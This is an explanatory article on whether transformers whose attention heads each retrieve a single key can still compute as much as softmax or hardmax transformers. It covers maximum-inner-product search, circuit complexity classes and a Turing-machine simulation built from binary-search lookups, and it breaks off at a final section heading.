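# Sparse attention as maximum-inner-product search: can a transformer that retrieves one key per query still compute everything?

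## Attention, hard attention and what it means for a transformer to compute something

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and large language models still use it. Its central operation is attention, in which the network, at each position in the sequence, scores the positions up to that point for relevance and combines information from them, with most of the weight on the highest scores. Ordinary attention gives every one of those positions at least a little weight, so it takes much more computation as texts grow longer. Sparse attention uses only a few of them. In the extreme case, each attention operation retrieves only the position that best matches its query. Finding that position is a maximum-inner-product search, a standard problem in computer science.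 Whether a transformer restricted this way can still compute everything that an ordinary one can depends a good deal on what "compute" means.

### One attention head

A vector is a list of numbers. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the inner product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another, where each entry of the new vector is a weighted sum of the entries of the old one. Training a transformer mostly means adjusting the numbers in its matrices.

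A decoder transformer, the kind that generates text, first assigns each position i a vector xᵢ, the sum of one vector for the token and another for its place in the sequence. An attention head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O. In the formulation of Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, the head computes a query, a key and a value for every position:

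qᵢ = Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = K xᵢ,  vᵢ = V xᵢ

A query works like a search request, a key like the label on a stored item and a value like the item itself. The head then scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted sum of the values:

sᵢⱼ = ⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

zᵢ = O (αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ)

Here ⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩ is the inner product, d is the number of entries in a key, and exp(s) is e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power s. The second line is the softmax function. Both sums stop at i because causal masking gives each position access only to itself and earlier positions.

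The first position therefore needs one inner product and the second needs two, so each head computes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 inner products for n tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small models with six layers of eight heads each on Sudoku puzzles. On a sequence of 16,384 tokens, each of the 48 heads computes about 134 million inner products, and the whole model computes about 6.4 billion. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the count.

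Causal masking prevents later tokens from changing the keys and values of earlier ones, so a model generating text can store these in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The model must still compare each new query with every key in the cache, and the cache grows with every token.

Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and the layer adds all their outputs to xᵢ. It then passes the result through a small feed-forward network, which acts on each position separately, and adds that output too. The running sum at each position across layers is called the residual stream. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so any restriction on it limits what information from the rest of the input can reach a position. After the last layer, the model takes the inner product of the final position's vector with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and outputs the token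 with the highest result.

### Four ways to turn scores into weights

Softmax is one of several rules for weighting keys by their scores. Hardmax attention splits all the weight equally among the keys that share the highest score. One-key attention returns the value of a single highest-scoring key and breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost. Top-k attention keeps the k highest-scoring keys and applies softmax only to those, so with k = 1 it becomes one-key attention.

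Suppose a head computes the scores 1, 2, 0, 2 for four positions whose values are the bits 1, 1, 0, 0. The second and fourth positions tie for the highest score.

| Kind of attention | Weights on the four positions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.15, 0.40, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Hardmax | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-key, leftmost wins | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| One-key, rightmost wins | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
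| Top-k with k = 3 | 0.16, 0.42, 0, 0.42 | 0.58 |

Changing only the tie rule changes the one-key output from 1 to 0. If the second and fourth positions both held the value 1, hardmax and both one-key rules would return 1. A head is tie-invariant if all keys that share the top score carry the same value.

Ties also determine how each rule relates to softmax. If the four scores are multiplied by 10, softmax puts about 0.49999 on each of the tied positions and almost nothing elsewhere. As the multiplier grows, the weights approach those of hardmax. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) expresses this limit as softmax with the temperature going to zero. The weights never approach one-key weights, because tied scores remain equal after multiplication. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore reserve the word "hardmax" for the averaging rule and remark that one-key variants have no direct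 connection to softmax. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one-key attention as the limit of softmax when one score far exceeds the others. This is compatible with Brösamle and Eckstein's remark because it assumes that there is no tie.

A hardmax model can always imitate a one-key model. Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, do this by subtracting j/N from the score of position j. With N = 100, the scores above become 0.99, 1.98, −0.03 and 1.96, so the second position alone has the highest score. N must be large enough to keep untied scores in order, so it depends on the length of the input. No comparable trick lets a one-key model imitate a hardmax model.

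The literature names these rules inconsistently. Hao and colleagues call the one-key rule "unique hard attention" and hardmax "averaging hard attention", and many later papers use their abbreviations, UHAT and AHAT. According to the survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Hahn in 2020 used plain "hard attention" for the one-key rule, while Pérez and colleagues in 2021 used the same words for hardmax, which Merrill and colleagues called "saturated" attention a year later. Two theorems about "hard attention" can therefore seem to contradict each other when both are correct. The survey itself uses "leftmost-hard", "rightmost-hard" and "average-hard". Top-k attention comes from the engineering literature, where it is usually classed as sparse attention.

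It is also unclear which idealisation is closer to real models. Strobl and colleagues cite an argument that hardmax approximates how trained transformers behave, and Amiri and colleagues point to interpretability studies in which heads concentrate on a few positions. In *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, Lin and Barcelo (2025) consider it an open question whether the theory of either rule is a good guide to softmax transformers.

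### What counts as computing a function

Most of the theory concerns yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols, and two recur throughout. Parity is whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, and majority is whether more than half of the bits are 1. The string 10110 has three 1s, so both answers are yes. (Hao and colleagues define parity by an even number of 1s and count a tie as a majority, but neither choice changes how hard the problems are.) A model has to answer correctly on strings of every length, because with a cap on length there would be only finitely many strings, and a lookup table could store every answer.

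A transformer can answer in a single pass, running the input through its layers once and giving the answer at the last position. It can also use a chain of thought, generating intermediate tokens and reading them back before it answers. For parity on 10110, it could write the parity of each successive prefix, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where the last bit is the answer. Each step needs only the bit just written and one new bit of input. A chain of thought makes the model much more powerful, because a single pass through a six-layer model allows six rounds of communication between positions however long the input is, whereas each generated token adds another pass through all six layers.

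Theorists also differ over what may grow with the length of the input. In the strictest sense, one fixed set of weights handles every length. Even then, something must grow, because telling n positions apart takes about log₂ n bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 positions and 20 for a million. A 2024 construction by Merrill and Sabharwal keeps the number of layers and the length of the vectors fixed and lets the numerical precision grow logarithmically. Brösamle and Eckstein restrict the entries of the residual stream to −1, 0 and 1 and let the depth and width grow logarithmically instead. Amiri and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, as long as the number of layers and heads stays bounded. Such a permissive definition would weaken a proof that something is possible, but it strengthens impossibility proofs, which are the subject of their paper.

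All of these questions concern expressivity, which is whether some choice of weights computes the function, rather than learnability, which is whether training finds such weights. Parity is expressible but hard to learn. Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer that computes it in a single pass, yet in experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues, which Strobl and colleagues cite, transformers failed to learn parity even on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The leading explanation is that parity is highly sensitive to changes in its input. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so all 101 possible flips of a 101-bit string change the answer. For majority, the average is about 8, because a single flip matters only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. Amiri and colleagues explain the training failure with a result by Hahn and Rofin: a transformer can represent a function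 as sensitive as parity only at very sharp minima, which are settings of the weights that small changes ruin, and a chain of thought makes these minima much less sharp.

Expressivity results can still be informative about training. In the Sudoku experiments, six-layer models that wrote out a long search as a chain of thought failed on the longest puzzles. Brösamle and Eckstein's theory suggests using a larger model to fix this, while the earlier constructions suggest using more precise numbers. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while moving from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. This evidence comes from one task and one family of small models, and Brösamle and Eckstein warn that their result on regular languages (the patterns that a machine with finitely many states can recognise) overestimates what transformers learn. An impossibility proof applies to training without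 such caveats, because if no weights compute a function, no training run will find them.

### AC0, TC0 and Turing machines

Theorists measure the power of a single pass by comparing it with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, each of which computes a simple function of bits. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for all input lengths takes a family of circuits, one per length. AC0 is the class of problems that such families solve with AND, OR and NOT gates at constant depth and polynomial size. The depth does not grow with the input length n, and the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1.

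A shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute parity by checking the input against every string with an odd number of 1s, but for n bits there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such strings, or 524,288 for n = 20. Furst and colleagues proved in 1984 that no constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit of these gates can compute parity or majority. If the circuit can also use majority gates, majority takes essentially one gate. For parity, a majority gate with extra constant 0s or 1s as inputs can test whether at least k of the n bits are 1, and the circuit has one such gate for each k. Exactly k bits are 1 when the test for k passes and the test for k + 1 fails, so an OR over all odd k gives the parity.

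A single hardmax head does something similar for majority. If every key receives the same score, the head returns the average of the bits, which is the fraction of 1s, and the feed-forward network compares it with one half. A one-key head would return only a single bit. Hao and colleagues proved that one-key transformers in a single pass stay inside AC0, so they can compute neither parity nor majority. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* that hardmax transformers reach beyond AC0 but remain inside TC0.

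The output of a head that retrieves only one key can still depend on every position, because the head compares all the keys' scores to choose which one to retrieve. Amiri and colleagues give the example of AND, which is true when all n bits are 1. One head can compute it by scoring 0s above 1s, so that it retrieves a 0 if there is one anywhere in the input and a 1 otherwise.

The Turing machine, at the other end of the scale, has a finite table of rules and a tape of cells that it reads and writes one at a time, and it can carry out any algorithm. A class of models is Turing-complete if for every Turing machine some model in the class reproduces its output on every input. Transformers of fixed size and limited precision cannot do this in a single pass, because a Turing machine may run for any number of steps and the layers run only once. Pérez and colleagues showed that transformers with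 hardmax attention can do it with a chain of thought of unlimited length. Amiri and colleagues state a version for one-key attention, in which the length of the chain of thought is proportional to the machine's running time. Their version uses their permissive rules on size and allows an infinite token vocabulary.

Brösamle and Eckstein noticed that the heads in their own Turing-machine construction are all tie-invariant. Replacing hardmax with one-key attention throughout leaves every output the same, so retrieving one key per query loses nothing "for these constructions". This result applies to particular sets of weights. More generally, if some hardmax or softmax transformer performs a task, can a transformer in which every head reads one key also perform it with the same number of layers and heads, the same rule for how the model may grow, and the same choice of a single pass or a chain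 of thought? If not, how many more layers, keys or generated tokens would it need?

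## Why a hard attention head is a maximum-inner-product search

Maximum-inner-product search (MIPS) finds the vector in a stored set that has the largest inner product with a query vector. Neyshabur and Srebro (2014), in *On Symmetric and Asymmetric LSHs for Inner Product Search*, give recommendation systems as one use. The query vector describes a user, each stored vector describes a film, and the largest inner product belongs to the film that suits the user best. An attention head that reads only its highest-scoring key solves the same problem, with the keys as the stored vectors. For hardmax attention, the match is exact if ties don't affect the result. For softmax attention, it is approximate, and its accuracy depends mainly on how far the best score exceeds the others.

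### From the largest weight to the largest inner product

Suppose that key j has a larger inner product with the query qᵢ than key l has. Dividing both inner products by √d, a positive number, keeps them in order. So does the exponential function, because it always increases. Softmax then divides both results by the same positive sum, which also keeps them in order. The key with the largest attention weight is therefore the key with the largest inner product:

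argmaxⱼ αᵢⱼ = argmaxⱼ ⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩, over all positions j ≤ i

Here argmax means the position of the maximum. *IceFormer* (Mao, Ester and Li, 2024) starts from the same steps and uses them to speed up attention in models that are already trained.

The values play no part in the search. If a single key has the highest score, hardmax gives it a weight of 1, so after the search the head only has to look up that key's value and multiply it by O.

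Every head in every layer searches its own set of keys, so the Sudoku models of the previous section would need 48 separate indexes. Many current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before taking the inner product, but a hard attention head in these models is still a maximum-inner-product search. Each key's rotation depends only on its own position, so the model can rotate the key once and store the result.

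As an example, take four positions with two-dimensional keys and single numbers as values, and let O leave the values unchanged.

| Position | Key | Value | Inner product with query (2, 1) | Inner product with query (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 9 | 6 | 12 |

For the query (2, 1), position 1 has the highest score, so hardmax and one-key attention both output 6. Softmax puts weights of about 0.76, 0.19, 0.01 and 0.05 on the four positions and outputs 5.39.

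### What ties do to the identity

For the query (4, 1), positions 1 and 2 tie for the largest inner product. Hardmax averages their values and outputs 4, while a one-key head outputs either 6 or 2. No tie-breaking rule can make the one-key head output 4, because no position stores that value.

Choosing any one of the tied keys gives the same output as averaging over them exactly when the head is tie-invariant, meaning that the tied keys all have the same value after multiplication by O. If these values are the same, their average is that value. Conversely, if every choice gives the same output as the average, each value equals the average, so they are all the same. A head that is not tie-invariant can still happen to match the average under a particular tie-breaking rule. For example, if the tied values are 4, 2 and 6, the leftmost rule returns 4, which is also the average.

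Brösamle and Eckstein treat tie-invariance as a slight generalisation of having a unique highest score. The condition depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If the model uses a chain of thought, those inputs include every intermediate sequence it generates. The majority head from the previous section violates the condition on every input that contains both 0s and 1s.

### Turning the search into a nearest-neighbour search

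Much of the software for searching large sets of vectors looks for the stored vector at the smallest distance from the query, which is a slightly different problem. The squared distance between a query and a key is

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2⟨q, k⟩

where ‖k‖ is the norm, or length, of k. The term ‖q‖² is the same for every key. If all the keys have the same norm, the nearest key is also the one with the largest inner product. If their norms differ, a long key can win on inner product while lying far from the query. In the example, the squared distances from (2, 1) to the four keys are 10, 5, 8 and 2. Position 4 is nearest, although its inner product is only the third largest.

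Shrinking all the keys by a common factor does not change which one has the largest inner product with the query, but rescaling each key to length 1 can. It would turn the inner products 10, 8, 3 and 6 into 2, 2, 1 and 2, so three keys would tie for the largest.

Bachrach, Finkelstein and colleagues (2014), in *Speeding Up the Xbox Recommender System Using a Euclidean Transformation*, introduced a better fix, which Neyshabur and Srebro then used for hashing. Choose a number R at least as large as the longest key's norm, and give every vector one more coordinate:

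k′ = (k, √(R² − ‖k‖²)),  q′ = (q, 0)

Every new key has norm R. The inner products stay the same, because each key's new coordinate is multiplied by a 0 in the query. The squared distance becomes ‖q‖² + R² − 2⟨q, k⟩, which is smallest where the inner product is largest. In the example the longest key has norm 5, so R = 5 and the new keys are (3, 4, 0), (4, 0, 3), (0, 3, 4) and (3, 0, 4). Their squared distances from (2, 1, 0) are 10, 14, 24 and 18, so position 1, which has the largest inner product, is now nearest.

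The published versions of the reduction differ only in scaling. Neyshabur and Srebro first scale the keys to norm at most 1 and the query to norm 1, and Mao and colleagues include both steps in their formula. Haris (2024), in *kNN Attention Demystified*, uses the coordinate √(M − ‖k‖²) and gives the resulting norm as M. It is actually √M, so M has to bound the squared norms of the keys. This error doesn't affect the reduction, which only needs the norms to be equal.

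The reduction is exact, but it can make an approximate search less reliable. Suppose the sequence also contains the key (−30, −40), which points away from the query and has norm 50. R must now be at least 50, and the squared distances to the original four keys become 2485, 2489, 2499 and 2493. An exact search still finds position 1, but a search that allows a 1% error in distance could return any of the four. When a model generates text, R must also be at least as large as the norms of keys that do not exist yet.

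### How close softmax comes to hardmax

Trained transformers use softmax, so the identity describes them only to the extent that softmax puts nearly all its weight on the top-scoring keys. Let β be the score separation, the gap between the highest score and the next distinct one. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that for n keys the weights satisfy

Σⱼ |softmaxⱼ − hardmaxⱼ| ≤ 2n·e^(−β)

Softmax gives each key below the top score a weight of at most e^(−β), because the key's score is at least β below the best and the denominator includes the best key's exponential. There are fewer than n such keys, so their combined weight is less than n·e^(−β). Hardmax gives them zero weight and divides all of it among the top keys. Softmax therefore gives the lower keys too much weight and the top keys too little by the same amount, so the total error is exactly twice the lower keys' combined softmax weight.

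For a total error of at most 1% with n = 65,536, the bound requires

β ≥ ln(2 × 65,536 / 0.01) ≈ 16.4

Doubling the number of keys adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the requirement, and a million keys need about 19.1. In the four-key example, β is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 and the actual error is 0.47. The bound is 1.94, which is nearly useless because the error can never exceed 2. The bound is informative only when β is larger than ln n.

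That bound covers the worst case, in which all the other keys score just below the gap. Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, prove a stronger bound for scores that fall by at least γ with each step away from the best position. The error in the head's output is at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value, whatever the length, so γ ≈ 6 is enough for 1%. This requires scores far from the peak to be very low.

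A model can increase its separation by scaling up the matrices Q and K. Multiplying each matrix by a number c multiplies every score and β by c². The hardmax and one-key outputs stay the same because the order of the keys does not change. In the four-key example, c = 2 raises the separation from 1.41 to 5.66 and moves the softmax output from 5.39 to 5.99, close to the hardmax output of 6.

Because Brösamle and Eckstein's constructions use only the entries −1, 0 and 1, all inner products are whole numbers and distinct scores differ by at least 1/√d. With d = 128 this minimum difference is about 0.088, and raising it to 16.4 requires c ≈ 13.6. Their theorem requires c ≈ 13.3 for the same sizes. The theorem's construction also adds a feed-forward network after each attention layer, which rounds any entry within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number, so small errors cannot accumulate.

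Low numerical precision can remove the error altogether. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, notes that softmax exactly equals hardmax if the scaled gap is so large that the exponential of its negative rounds to zero.

### When the gap shrinks with length

A fixed c is enough only if the gap stays large as the input grows, and in many constructions it does not. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2024 construction of a Turing machine represents position i by the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is largest when the positions match, so a head can look up any position using vectors with four entries. But the vectors for neighbouring positions point in almost the same direction, so the inner product for a neighbour is only about 1/(2i⁴) smaller than for the correct position. At position 1,000, the difference is 5 × 10⁻¹³.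 Reducing the softmax error to 1% would require a c of about seven million, and doubling the input length would roughly quadruple it.

Hardmax and one-key attention avoid the large weights, but rounding can still make them fail when the gap is tiny. Brösamle and Eckstein found that in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the lookup first fails at position 7. The query for that position has a larger inner product with the key for position 6 than with its own key, so even an exact search over the rounded keys would return the wrong one. The first failure comes at position 61 in 32-bit numbers and at position 7,875 in 64-bit numbers. Their own constructions write positions in binary, which keeps the gap at 1/√d while d grows only with the logarithm of the length, so c needs to grow only about as fast as (log n)^(3/4).

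### What a softmax transformer can imitate

Yang and colleagues ask when softmax transformers can imitate hard-attention ones in general, with a fixed set of weights for inputs of every length. Hahn showed in 2020 that changing one symbol of an n-symbol input can change a softmax transformer's output by at most a constant divided by n. This holds if the weights are fixed, the position vectors stay bounded, and the steps applied to each position separately are Lipschitz, meaning that a change in their input causes at most a proportional change in their output. A hard-attention transformer has no such limit, since one changed symbol can redirect a head to a different key. Any imitation that keeps a fixed margin between yes and no must therefore drop one of Hahn's assumptions.

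One way is to divide the scores by a temperature τ that falls as the input gets longer, which has the same effect as multiplying Q and K by √(1/τ). Yang and colleagues prove that any hardmax transformer, with its weights unchanged, can be approximated by softmax in this way. If g(n) is the smallest score separation in any head on inputs of length n, the required multiplier 1/τ is at most of the order of

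(1/g(n)) · log(n·x(n)/g(n))

where x(n) is the size of the largest entry in the model's input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). A gap that shrinks like 1/n³, as in one family of constructions they discuss, needs a multiplier of the order of n³ log n. The constant in front grows exponentially with the number of layers, because each layer passes on and enlarges the errors of the one before. If the gap stays constant and the entries do not grow too fast, a multiplier of the order of log n suffices. Two groups have tried a temperature that falls this slowly in experiments, and Yang and colleagues report that it helped models handle inputs longer than those they had trained on.

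Imitating one-key attention is harder in one respect, because the model must also break ties. Yang and colleagues use much the same method as Hao and colleagues did for hardmax. They add j/(2n) to the score of position j to favour later positions, or subtract it to favour earlier ones. Even if distinct scores are at least 1 apart, neighbouring positions that were tied are then only 1/(2n) apart, so the scores need a multiplier proportional to n. For 1% error at n = 65,536, the multiplier is about 790,000. If the final length is not known in advance, the model can subtract 1/j instead, but the multiplier then grows with n².

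They use such terms to prove that softmax transformers with fixed weights and a temperature of 1/n can recognise every language recognised by one-key transformers that get information about position only from masking. Hahn's result implies that the factor n cannot be much improved. The proof builds a new softmax transformer from a logical formula for the language, so it does not preserve the number of layers. Before this proof, nobody had shown that softmax transformers could imitate one-key transformers at all.

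### When the search returns the wrong key

All of this assumes that the search finds the true maximum. Fast methods for large sets of keys usually don't guarantee that, and they often return a key whose inner product is high but not the highest. Locality-sensitive hashing, for example, sends similar vectors to the same bucket more often than dissimilar ones. Neyshabur and Srebro's definition sets one collision probability for vectors whose inner product with the query is at least S, and a lower one for vectors at or below some fraction of S. It sets no specific probability for vectors in between. With S = 10 and a fraction of 0.75, position 2 in the four-key example is one of these, since its inner product is 8. A one-key head that retrieved it would output 2 instead of 6.

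Retrieving a key that scores just below the maximum can still cause a large error in the output, because similar keys can have very different values. Suppose a head looks up a position by its 16-bit address, with each bit written as +1 or −1. The right key has an inner product of 16 with the query, and a key whose address differs in one bit has an inner product of 14, or 87.5% of the maximum. If the differing bit is the leading one, that key belongs to a token 32,768 positions away. Tie-invariance does not prevent this error, because it applies only to keys that share the highest score.

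How much a missed key matters depends on how much weight it should have had. If a search drops keys with a total softmax weight of δ and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, the output moves by

δ × (distance between the average dropped value and the average kept value)

where both averages use the softmax weights. *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) proves that δ is also exactly the total variation distance between the full and the truncated weights, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. A top-k head that misses a key with 5% of the weight shifts its output by 5% of that distance. Under one-key attention the best key has all the weight, so δ = 1 and the output moves the whole way to the wrong value. A top-k head whose best key carries 99% of the weight is almost as exposed if the search misses that key. Reading more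 keys helps there only if it makes the search more likely to include the best one.

A small error in the query can retrieve the wrong key, just as a faulty search can. Moving the query in the example from (3.99, 1) to (4.01, 1) switches the best key from position 1 to position 2. The one-key output then jumps from 6 to 2, while the softmax output changes by about 0.01. The retrieved value also feeds into the queries of later layers, so one wrong key can lead to others. Mao and colleagues chose their search method for high accuracy partly because errors from early layers compound in this way.

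Approximate search is harder for attention because standard vector indexes work best when queries and keys follow the same distribution, and attention computes them with different matrices. In *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing*, Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues (2025) examined one head of a Llama 3 model and found its queries and keys on opposite sides of the origin, with almost all inner products negative. When they grouped the keys into 1,024 clusters and assigned each query to the nearest one, single clusters received up to 10% of all queries. An index that searches only the query's own cluster can therefore miss the best key, even when that key's score is far above the rest.

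## The case that one key is enough: simulating a Turing machine by lookups

The main argument that one key per query is enough, assuming every search returns the best key, is that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine this way. A Turing machine can carry out any algorithm, yet at each step it uses only its current state and the symbol in one cell of its tape. A transformer with a chain of thought can find that symbol through a series of lookups, each reading a single key. Brösamle and Eckstein showed how to build such a transformer for any Turing machine and any limit on its running time.

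### Generated tokens instead of a tape

A Turing machine reads and writes through a tape head, which sits on one cell and moves at most one cell per step. A transformer has no tape, and it cannot change a token after generating it. In 2021, Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic got around this by having a transformer generate one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The contents of the tape follow from these tokens, because a cell holds whatever the machine last wrote there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls this way of storing the machine's history the key idea in such proofs.

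Pérez and colleagues used an encoder-decoder transformer, in which one network reads the input and another generates the output. Brösamle and Eckstein use only a decoder, as most current language models do. To generate the next step, their model needs the current state, the tape head's position and the symbol in the cell under the head. The latest step's token contains the state. The head's position depends on all the moves so far. The symbol is in the token for the latest step that wrote to that cell, and this token may be anywhere in the sequence.

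### A small machine, step by step

Brösamle and Eckstein illustrate their method with a machine that replaces ab with cb, running on the input aab. If the input contains only the letters a and b, seven rules are enough for such a machine:

| State | Symbol read | New state | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scan | a | saw-a | a | right |
| scan | b | scan | b | right |
| scan | blank | halt | blank | stay |
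| saw-a | a | saw-a | a | right |
| saw-a | b | back | b | left |
| saw-a | blank | halt | blank | stay |
| back | a | scan | c | right |

The machine starts in the state "scan" on cell 0. It moves right until it finds a b after an a, goes back one cell to replace the a with a c, and carries on.

The model receives five tokens, at positions 0 to 4: a marker for the start of the input, the three letters and a marker for the end. It then generates the tokens below. The last column gives the position of the key the model reads the symbol from. It does this lookup at the position just before the new token.

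| Position | Generated token | Cell read | Positions that wrote to the cell | Key read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Step 1: saw-a, a, right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Step 2: saw-a, a, right | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7–10 | Position block: tape head on cell 2 | | | |
| 11 | Step 3: back, b, left | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | Step 4: scan, c, right | 1 | 2, 6 | 6 |
| 13–16 | Position block: tape head on cell 2 | | | |
| 17 | Step 5: scan, b, right | 2 | 3, 11 | 11 |
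| 18 | Step 6: halt, blank, stay | 3 | none | 0 |
| 19 | Marker for the start of the output | | | |
| 20 | a | 0 | 1, 5 | 5 |
| 21 | c | 1 | 2, 6, 12 | 12 |
| 22 | b | 2 | 3, 11, 17 | 17 |
| 23 | Marker for the end of the output | 3 | 18 | 18 |

Cell 1 shows why the model has to find the latest write. By the time it generates the output, three tokens have written to that cell. Positions 2 and 6 hold an a, and only position 12 holds the c. If no token has written to a cell, as with cell 3 at step 6, the lookup returns the marker at position 0 and the model treats the cell as blank.

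A position block gives the tape head's position in binary between two markers, with the least significant bit first, so cell 2 becomes 0, 1. In this example, the model writes a block after every two steps and uses two bits for the position. In the theorem, a single number r is both the number of bits in every address and the number of steps between blocks. The theorem requires r to be even and the whole sequence to have at most 2ʳ tokens. For this run, r would be 6, and the machine would halt before the first block was due.

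### How the model finds the right key

At position 11, the model has just recorded step 3, in which the tape head moved left. To generate step 4, it uses these lookups:

| Purpose | Key read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the tape head's position before step 3 | 10 | Cell 2, so the left move puts it on cell 1 |
| Check for any write to cell 1 | 2 or 6 | Yes |
| Check for one at positions 16–31 | 0 | No |
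| Check for one at positions 8–15 | 0 | No |
| Check for one at positions 4–7 | 6 | Yes |
| Check for one at positions 6–7 | 6 | Yes |
| Check for one at position 7 | 0 | No |
| Fetch the symbol at position 6 | 6 | a |

The five range checks are a binary search for the position of the latest write. Each check determines one bit, starting with the most significant. The answers no, no, yes, yes, no give 00110, which is 6 in binary. The feed-forward network now has the state "back" and the symbol a. It has one neuron for each combination of state and symbol, and the matching neuron produces the token for step 4.

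A single attention head performs each check. Its keys contain the address of the cell that a token wrote to and the token's own position, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Each correct bit therefore adds 1 to the inner product and each wrong bit subtracts 1. Once the model knows j bits of the position, the inner products in the next check are as follows:

- r + j + 1 for a token that wrote to the right cell and lies in the range
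- r + j for the marker at position 0
- at most r + j − 1 for every other token

The head therefore retrieves a matching token if there is one and the marker otherwise. The marker has value 0 and every other token has value 1, so the retrieved value is 1 if there is a match and 0 if not.

The transformer computes the tape head's position from the latest position block. The marker at the end of the block reads the r bits before it, two in each layer, since each bit is at a known distance. It also reads the state from the last step before the block. Each later step's token reads the head's position from the token just before it and adds its own move. This takes one layer per token, because each token needs the result of the one before. The blocks limit this chain to at most about r tokens. Without them, it would go back to the start of the run, and the number of layers would grow in proportion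 to the running time.

Brösamle and Eckstein note that a 2022 construction by Wei, Chen and Ma already used the binary search. That construction didn't have to recover the tape head's position, because it passed the full internal vector from each position to the next instead of generating tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers machines with several tapes, which can be much faster than machines with one. For a machine with K tapes and a time limit of T steps, it gives a hardmax transformer that produces the machine's output whenever the input has length at most T and the machine halts within T steps. All entries of the residual stream are −1, 0 or 1, and so are the weights, except the constants added inside the feed-forward networks. If the machine takes t steps on an input of length n, the whole sequence has at most 4 + 2n + 4t tokens, including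 the input and output.

For a time limit of T steps, let r be the smallest even number for which 2ʳ is at least 4 + 6T. The model has 5r/2 + 8 layers. About r/2 of them read the position blocks, r pass the tape head's position along, and another r carry out the binary search. Each layer has 3K heads, and each key has 4r − 1 entries. Because r grows with the logarithm of T, raising the limit from a million steps to a billion increases the number of layers from 68 to 93.

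Brösamle and Eckstein also calculate what a model with GPT-3's dimensions could simulate. Its 96 layers and 128-entry keys allow r = 32, which is enough for about 4.3 billion tokens and a time limit of roughly half a billion steps. Its feed-forward networks are large enough for a machine with 3 tapes, 10 symbols and 49 states. The softmax version with rounded attention weights needs twice as many layers, which reduces r to 16, the sequence to 65,536 tokens and the time limit to around 8,000 steps. These bounds are loose because the construction wastes many layers. To check the construction, they wrote a program that turns a Turing machine into transformer weights, and ran it on a few thousand small random machines that halted with a valid output.

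The theorem is weaker than Turing completeness in the sense of the first section, because it gives a different transformer for each time limit, and none of them handles every input of a machine whose running time is unbounded. A lookup table could in principle also simulate the machine up to a time limit, but it would need an entry for each of the 2ᵀ strings of T bits, while the transformer's parameter count grows only as (log T)³.

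### Summaries that replace the context

Brösamle and Eckstein prove a second theorem for long computations that use little memory. In it, the model sometimes writes a summary of the machine, which gives the state and the contents of the tapes, with each tape head's cell marked. It then discards all earlier tokens and continues from the summary alone. The model only has to tell apart positions within the segment from one summary to the next, so its size depends on a limit on the number of tape cells, not on the number of steps.

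The model would use most of its tokens to copy the tape if it wrote summaries too often, and its context would become much longer than the tape if it wrote them too rarely. It therefore starts a new summary when the current segment is about four times as long as the summary or input at its start. Multiplying a binary number by 4 shifts its bits by two places, so the feed-forward network can detect when to start a summary by comparing bits. For a machine that uses s cells, each segment has at most 8(s + 3) tokens, and all the segments together have at most 8t + 2n + 4.

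For a machine that runs for a trillion steps on 1,000 cells, this version needs 43 layers and a context of at most 8,024 tokens. The version without summaries needs 118 layers and a context that could reach about four trillion tokens. Yang, Srebro, McAllester and Li had proved a similar result in 2025 for a method called PENCIL. Their model has a fixed size, but it needs more precise numbers as the space limit grows.

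### Why any of the tied keys will do

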